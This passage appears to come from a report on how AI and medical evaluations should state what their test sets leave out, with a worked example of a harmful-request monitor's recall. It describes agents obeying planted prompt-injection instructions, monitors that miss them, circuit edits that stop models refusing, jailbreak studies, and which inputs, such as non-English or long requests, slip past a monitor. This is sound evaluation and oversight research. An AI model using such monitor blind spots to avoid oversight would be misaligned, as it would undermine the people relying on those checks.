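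Zhang and colleagues left out two of the benchmark's tasks, addition and simple multiple-choice questions about colours, because the models made only seven errors on the first and five on the second. They also left out the task of choosing a later year, on which GPT-2 small makes no errors. These omissions are reasonable, because even if a circuit reproduced three of seven errors, the 95% interval for its error agreement would run from about 10% to 82%. But as a result, nobody knows whether circuits explain errors on the tasks that models do best, which are also the ones researchers find most suitable for circuit analysis.

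Filtering can also remove difficult prompts within a task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) builds circuits for the concept of being alive from 500 high-margin examples, then tests them on the rest of a filtered dataset. A second run used only the 3,076 examples that passed the filter for all four models, and it gave mostly the same circuits. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on each model having its own favourable set, but neither run includes the examples the filter removed.

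### Explaining a capability or explaining an answer

One defense of these tests is that a circuit is meant to explain a capability, such as identifying the indirect object, and not every output. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally do a task well for the analysis to be meaningful. If a model can't subtract, there may be no subtraction mechanism to find. In one part of their benchmark, they drop every example the model gets wrong, which requires knowing the right answers. They suggest that later work could extend this part to failures.

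One circuit score rewards finding components that help the model do the task, and another measures how closely the circuit follows the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the second for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. But this score still uses average preferences, and it averages over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, so half of it comes from circuits that keep at least half the network. Gemma's circuits for the hard science questions scored 0.055, where 0 is perfect, although the circuit with 1% of the connections missed nearly half of the errors.

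*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) draws the same distinction between a capability and a single answer, and builds a separate circuit for each question. Its score penalizes a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. On questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its behaviour on average. Much remains unexplained, but this is the right kind of test for someone who wants to know why a medical system recommended surgery for a particular patient. If that recommendation was wrong, a capability circuit might give the correct answer instead, and so fail to explain the system's actual decision.

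The narrower claim can support attempts to change a model. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists work that uses circuits to stop a model from refusing requests, or to make it unlearn information in a way that survives compression. A developer can test the edited model directly, so the circuit only has to identify useful places to intervene, though it may miss some. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main heads that copy the right name, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Removing the known components of a dangerous capability could likewise leave it almost intact.

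A capability circuit can also suggest where a model will fail. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a second mention of Mary would confuse the detection of repeated names, and adding one raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

The narrower claim can't rule out other ways the model might produce a behaviour, because the parts left out of the circuit may matter only on rare prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that any guarantee would need a description that holds for all inputs. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) applies circuits to prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and checks faithfulness on 50 test prompts. Even if a circuit matched the model on all 50, it could disagree on up to about 6% of similar prompts. A successful jailbreak is a failure of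 the model, so agreement on prompts the model handles safely would be weak evidence that the circuit explains the jailbreak.

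## What a safety report should state about coverage

Readers can correct for a restricted test set only if the evaluators say what they left out. Medical journals have asked researchers for this information since 2003, and EU law will soon require some of it from companies that sell high-risk AI systems. In 2026 several researchers proposed reporting rules for AI evaluations.

### What medical journals ask for

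STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies of how well a medical test detects a disease. Several of the 30 items in *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) concern coverage. Researchers should state who was eligible and whether they enrolled everyone in turn, a random selection or whoever was convenient. They should say which cutoffs they chose in advance, and include a diagram of how participants moved through the study and a table comparing the test's results with the reference standard. The 3×2 table is an extended form of that table. They should also report how they handled "indeterminate index test or reference standard results" (item 15), where the index test is the one under study.

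*PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a related checklist for dentists, adds that the diagram should show the number of indeterminate results and missing data. Such a diagram for the Danish eye study would show how many photographs dropped out at each stage.

Item 15 doesn't tell researchers how to handle indeterminate results. Sensitivity on the Danish photographs ranges from 63.2% to 84.2% depending on how the ungradable ones are treated, and any of the treatments would satisfy the item if the researchers named it. Readers also need the counts so they can calculate the results under the other treatments.

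Many researchers ignore these items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies published in European Radiology in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% described how the researchers handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included the table of results. Bossuyt and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of STARD, from 2003, led researchers to report only 1.4 more items on average.

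A version for AI, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues' *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, followed in September 2025. It is longer than the general list, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of such checklists, warns that the length may discourage people from using it. Randomized trials of medical AI have a separate checklist, CONSORT-AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that 98.6% of trial reports stated the system's intended use in the title or abstract. None of the reports to which the item applied described how the researchers had managed the quality of the input data, so readers could not tell what had happened to poor inputs.

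### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, to give instructions to deployers, the organizations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 13*). The instructions must state the system's "intended purpose", the accuracy that the provider has tested and "which can be expected", and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. The Act also requires providers to declare the accuracy metrics they used (European Commission, *Article 15*).

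These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the 2028 date probably applies to eye screening software.

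Article 13 comes closer to requiring companies to state an applicability domain than to requiring them to state coverage. A company could declare the sensitivity of its eye screening software on gradable photographs and list poor image quality as a circumstance that lowers it. A clinic would then know that blurred photographs reduce sensitivity, but not that a fifth of its own photographs might be blurred. The phrase "which can be expected" could be read more strictly, as requiring the company to declare the accuracy to expect in ordinary use, including on poor photographs. On either reading, the article doesn't require the company to report how many inputs it excluded from its tests. The article also covers only high-risk systems, and the Act deals with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in a separate chapter.

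### Proposals for AI evaluations

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed an "evaluation contract" in which evaluators state the claim they want to establish before deciding what data would support it. They define the capability and check that the measured outcome represents it. They specify the opportunities for failure, such as miles driven, and the conditions of use that the claim covers. They also document how events were recorded and classified, who had access to the data, and how they built any comparison. The contract is more general than the RAVE checklist for crash studies because it is meant for any deployed AI system.

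Lin and colleagues also want developers to plan the evaluation before deployment, because nobody can later recover information that the system didn't record. For example, an operator that keeps no record of requests that bypass a monitor can't count them afterwards. But the contract is only a concept so far, and Lin and colleagues say its use outside driving needs further study.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes a more detailed contract for monitors that read a model's activations. It has eight fields:

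- what the monitor predicts
- what information a rival method could use
- which cases must not appear in both training and test data
- when the monitor reads its score
- what counts as one case
- the rival method itself
- how the evaluator set the threshold
- what the monitor costs

The false positive rate can depend heavily on what counts as a case. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and each task has ten steps, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks, assuming the errors are independent.

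Gao applied the contract to four tests. In one, an AI agent read text containing planted instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. One version of the monitor had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, and at that threshold the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

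An evaluator also needs enough harmless cases to set a threshold at all. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α, the number of independent harmless cases must be at least

m = log(0.05)/log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 cases, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention. An evaluator could instead have reported a false positive rate of 0%, even though the monitor had no coverage.

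Sometimes a monitor does not score the dangerous step. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) describes an automatic check on the records of AI agents that use software tools. The check blocks a release unless the record contains a score from an identified monitor for every risky use of a tool. In two invented examples, a run passed when the monitor scored all three risky steps and failed when it scored only one, missing a money transfer and the deletion of a record.

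Solozobov stresses that this check measures coverage, not accuracy, so a monitor that scored every step wrongly would pass. Each team also decides which steps count as risky. The default is every step that uses tools, but a team could reach 100% coverage by classifying only the monitored steps as risky.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make the broadest proposal, a 37-item checklist for safety benchmarks, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They reviewed 210 benchmarks and found a statement of excluded risks in only 72 (34%). Benchmark designers who follow the checklist would list excluded risks and assumptions about use, such as English text only or a single exchange with the user.

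It also asks them to weight failure rates by how common each kind of request is in real use. For each category, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by that category's share of real conversations. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The last column below follows from their formula.

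| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real use | Not refused, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the model would fail to refuse about 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. (The paper's figures for the last two rows, equivalent to about 1,150 and 120, don't follow from its formula and put those rows in the opposite order.) The calculation assumes the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests of the same kind. That may be wrong if the benchmark's requests are blunter, as the results for harm monitors suggest.

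Yu and colleagues also recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. This is reasonable if the benchmark leaves out the harder inputs. But some benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, leave out the easy ones, and their failure rates may be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

### A minimum report

The table lists eight pieces of information that would let a reader judge whether a claim fits its test set. The second column gives the closest existing rule or proposal for each.

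| What the report should state | Closest existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. The deployment population, and how the evaluators know what it contains | Lin and colleagues |
| 2. How many inputs they excluded for each reason | STARD's flow diagram |
| 3. Each exclusion rule, and whether they fixed it before seeing results | STARD, which asks about timing for cutoffs but not for eligibility rules |
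| 4. Whether a user can apply the rule to a new input | The OECD's principle of a defined domain, in part |
| 5. The in-domain score together with its coverage | STARD for the score, Solozobov for coverage |
| 6. A score or bounds for all inputs | Yu and colleagues, in part |
| 7. How the excluded inputs differ from the rest | Article 13's performance for particular groups, in part |
| 8. What happens to the excluded inputs in use | Solozobov, in part |

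The existing rules are weakest on the fourth and eighth items, which determine whether excluded inputs become silent failures. A developer could follow STARD closely without mentioning that the product will answer inputs its researchers excluded. STARD includes an item on the test's intended use and clinical role, but a description of these may not cover other uses.

Most items on the list describe the test, so a developer can fill them in before release. The first and last items may need updating afterwards, because users change and operators reconfigure their systems.

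### The report filled in for one monitor

Suppose a company sells a monitor for harmful requests to a chatbot and advertises that it catches 96% of them. The company designed it for English requests of up to 2,000 words. To test it, the company took a random sample of 20,000 requests from one month of a customer's traffic. It set aside 3,000 that were not in English and 1,000 English ones that were too long. Two reviewers read the other 16,000 and agreed that 750 were harmful. They disagreed about 60, which the company dropped. The monitor flagged 720 of the 750, or 96%.

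Nobody had read the 4,000 requests the company set aside, so nobody knew how many were harmful. If all were harmful and the monitor missed every one, its recall over the whole sample would be 720 out of 4,750, or 15%. If it caught them all, its recall would be 99%. These bounds are even wider than those for an error rate, because both the number of harmful requests and the number the monitor missed are unknown.

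The company then asked reviewers to read a random 500 of the non-English requests and 200 of the long ones, and ran the monitor on them. The reviewers agreed on every request. They found 30 harmful ones in the first group, of which the monitor had flagged 15, and 14 in the second, of which it had flagged four. Scaling these up gives estimates for the whole sample:

| Requests | Number | Harmful | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
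|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, up to 2,000 words | 16,000 | 750 | 720 | 30 | 96% |
| Not in English | 3,000 | about 180 | about 90 | about 90 | about 50% |
| English, over 2,000 words | 1,000 | about 70 | about 20 | about 50 | about 29% |
| All | 20,000 | about 1,000 | about 830 | about 170 | about 83% |

The 95% interval for the overall recall is roughly 78% to 87%. The monitor flagged 24 of the 60 disputed requests, and the recall estimate would stay between 80% and 83% no matter which of the 60 were really harmful.

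The company can now complete the list:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Deployment population | All requests to one customer's chatbot in one month, from a random sample of 20,000 |
| 2. Exclusions | 3,000 not in English, 1,000 too long, 60 disputed |
| 3. Rules and timing | The company fixed all three rules before it ran the monitor |
| 4. Use on new inputs | Software can check language and length, but the third rule needs two reviewers |
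| 5. In-domain score and coverage | 96% recall, on about 75% of the harmful requests |
| 6. Score for all inputs | About 83% recall (78% to 87%) |
| 7. How the excluded requests differ | They are harmful slightly more often (6% and 7%, against 4.7%), and the monitor misses at least half of the harmful ones |
| 8. What happens to them in use | The monitor scores non-English requests as usual and reads only the first 2,000 words of long ones, without warning anyone |

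The advertised claim should therefore read something like "The monitor catches 96% of harmful requests in English of up to 2,000 words, and about 83% of all harmful requests." A customer who relied on the original claim would expect the monitor to miss about 40 of every 1,000 harmful requests, but it misses about 170.

The customer can also use the eighth entry to decide what to fix. The monitor gives every request a score, so it would pass a check like Solozobov's, but the score is much less reliable for 4,000 of the 20,000 requests. The customer could send the long requests to human reviewers. If the reviewers caught 90% of the harmful ones, overall recall would rise to about 87%, but they would have to read 1,000 requests to find about 43 that the monitor would have missed. Non-English requests account for more of the missed harm than the long ones do, so a customer with many users abroad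 might do better to translate those first and measure the monitor's recall again.

A complete report would give false positives for each group in the same way. To claim that the monitor prevents harmful answers, the company would also need the recall on requests that the customer's model doesn't refuse.

### What published evaluations state

Yu and colleagues applied their 37-item checklist to AIR 2024 and judged that the benchmark fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. It did well at comparing the risks it covers with those in earlier benchmarks, but only partly documented the risks it excludes. It reports refusal rates without confidence intervals and doesn't adjust them for how common each risk is in real use. AIR 2024 tests models alone with single requests, so it can't show what happens to a harmful request when there is a monitor or a longer conversation.

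Reflection AI's report on monitoring the reasoning of its Beam model is clearer about exclusions, since it states which questions were dropped and why. But it doesn't estimate how much of the model's real use resembles the remaining questions, and an operator would need dozens of extra responses to apply the exclusion rule to a new question.

Waymo's crash figures come closer to the full list because they cover every driverless mile and treat motorways separately. They are easier to produce than a monitor's recall, since a car records its mileage automatically and most serious crashes are hard to miss, while a chatbot operator has no similar count of harmful requests.

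### When nobody can label the excluded inputs

One objection to the sixth item is that evaluators often exclude inputs because they have no reference standard for them. They can still report how many there are, and a small number may be enough to show that these inputs could not change the result much. In the example, the 60 disputed requests could change recall by only about three points.

If the number is large, a better examination may provide the missing answer, as it did for the Danish eyes. For example, a monitor's evaluators could ask a specialist to review disputed requests about chemistry. When no examination would help, the evaluators can still report how often the monitor raises an alarm on the disputed inputs, which an operator needs to know to plan the workload.

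Wide bounds are also worth publishing. A reader who learns only that a monitor has 96% recall on its test set may assume it does about as well elsewhere. Bounds of 15% to 99% show that nobody has checked. Cochran's complaint that such bounds are useless is fair if the reader must choose between two methods immediately, but a buyer can also ask the company to label a sample.

### What the extra work costs

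Several items take almost no effort to report, because evaluators already know what they excluded and when they wrote the exclusion rule. In their checklist, Yu and colleagues rate documenting excluded risks and reporting confidence intervals as low effort. They rate matching a benchmark to real use as high effort because it requires continuing data on what users ask.

Sampling keeps the cost of labels down. In the example, the company's reviewers had already read 16,000 requests. Reading another 700 (4% more) replaced bounds of 15% to 99% with an interval of 78% to 87%. Each extra label may cost more, since some require people who read other languages.

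Random sampling works less well for rare harms. If reviewers read 500 of the 3,000 non-English requests and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18 of the 3,000 are harmful. That is far too many to ignore if the requests could help someone build a weapon. Evaluators would have to write or translate harmful requests themselves, as Karne and Gaikwad did. Testing the monitor on these requests can estimate its recall for each kind, but not how often users make them, so the report would have to give recall for each kind without an overall figure.

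People are also less likely to complete longer checklists. Medical researchers have often left out STARD's item on indeterminate results, and there is little reason to expect AI developers to do better with a voluntary list. Automatic checks such as Solozobov's avoid this problem because a missing entry blocks the release. Gao's software similarly lowers the level of claim that an evaluation can support if evidence is missing, and none of his four monitors qualified as a proven alarm. But such software can check only that an entry is present and consistent with the data. A person still has to judge whether the deployment population in the first item is the real one.

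### Publishing a system's weak points

The most serious objection is that the seventh item could help attackers. If they read that a monitor catches only half of harmful non-English requests, they will know to avoid English. The danger is real, but secrecy may offer little protection when the weakness is obvious. Gaikwad found unsafe replies in five languages by translating 75 requests from a public benchmark, and an attacker could do the same as easily. Secrecy is more useful for a weakness that takes skill or money to find.

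A company can publish the totals and withhold the details. In the example, it could state that recall is 96% on the intended requests, that these include about 75% of all harmful requests, and that overall recall is about 83%. A reader could then calculate that the monitor catches about 44% of the other harmful requests, but wouldn't learn what those requests look like. The customer would still need the details, because it wouldn't know to send long requests to a reviewer unless it knew that length is a problem. Article 13 is a model for this, because it requires instructions for deployers but not for the general public.

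Withholding details also makes it easier for a company to exaggerate. Lin and colleagues describe a conflict between access and independence, since the organization with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result. Outsiders often can't do an evaluation without the operators' data, so Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude operators. They recommend outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to the data.

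A score can be published even when the evidence behind it is confidential. In the first Ames challenge, for example, the organizers scored the tools against unpublished test results. An outside evaluator could do the same for a monitor by drawing its own sample of the operator's traffic and publishing the first six items and the last, after removing any details that would help an attacker. The evaluator would need access to the excluded requests as well as the tested ones, because with the tested ones alone it could confirm the 96% but not the 83%.
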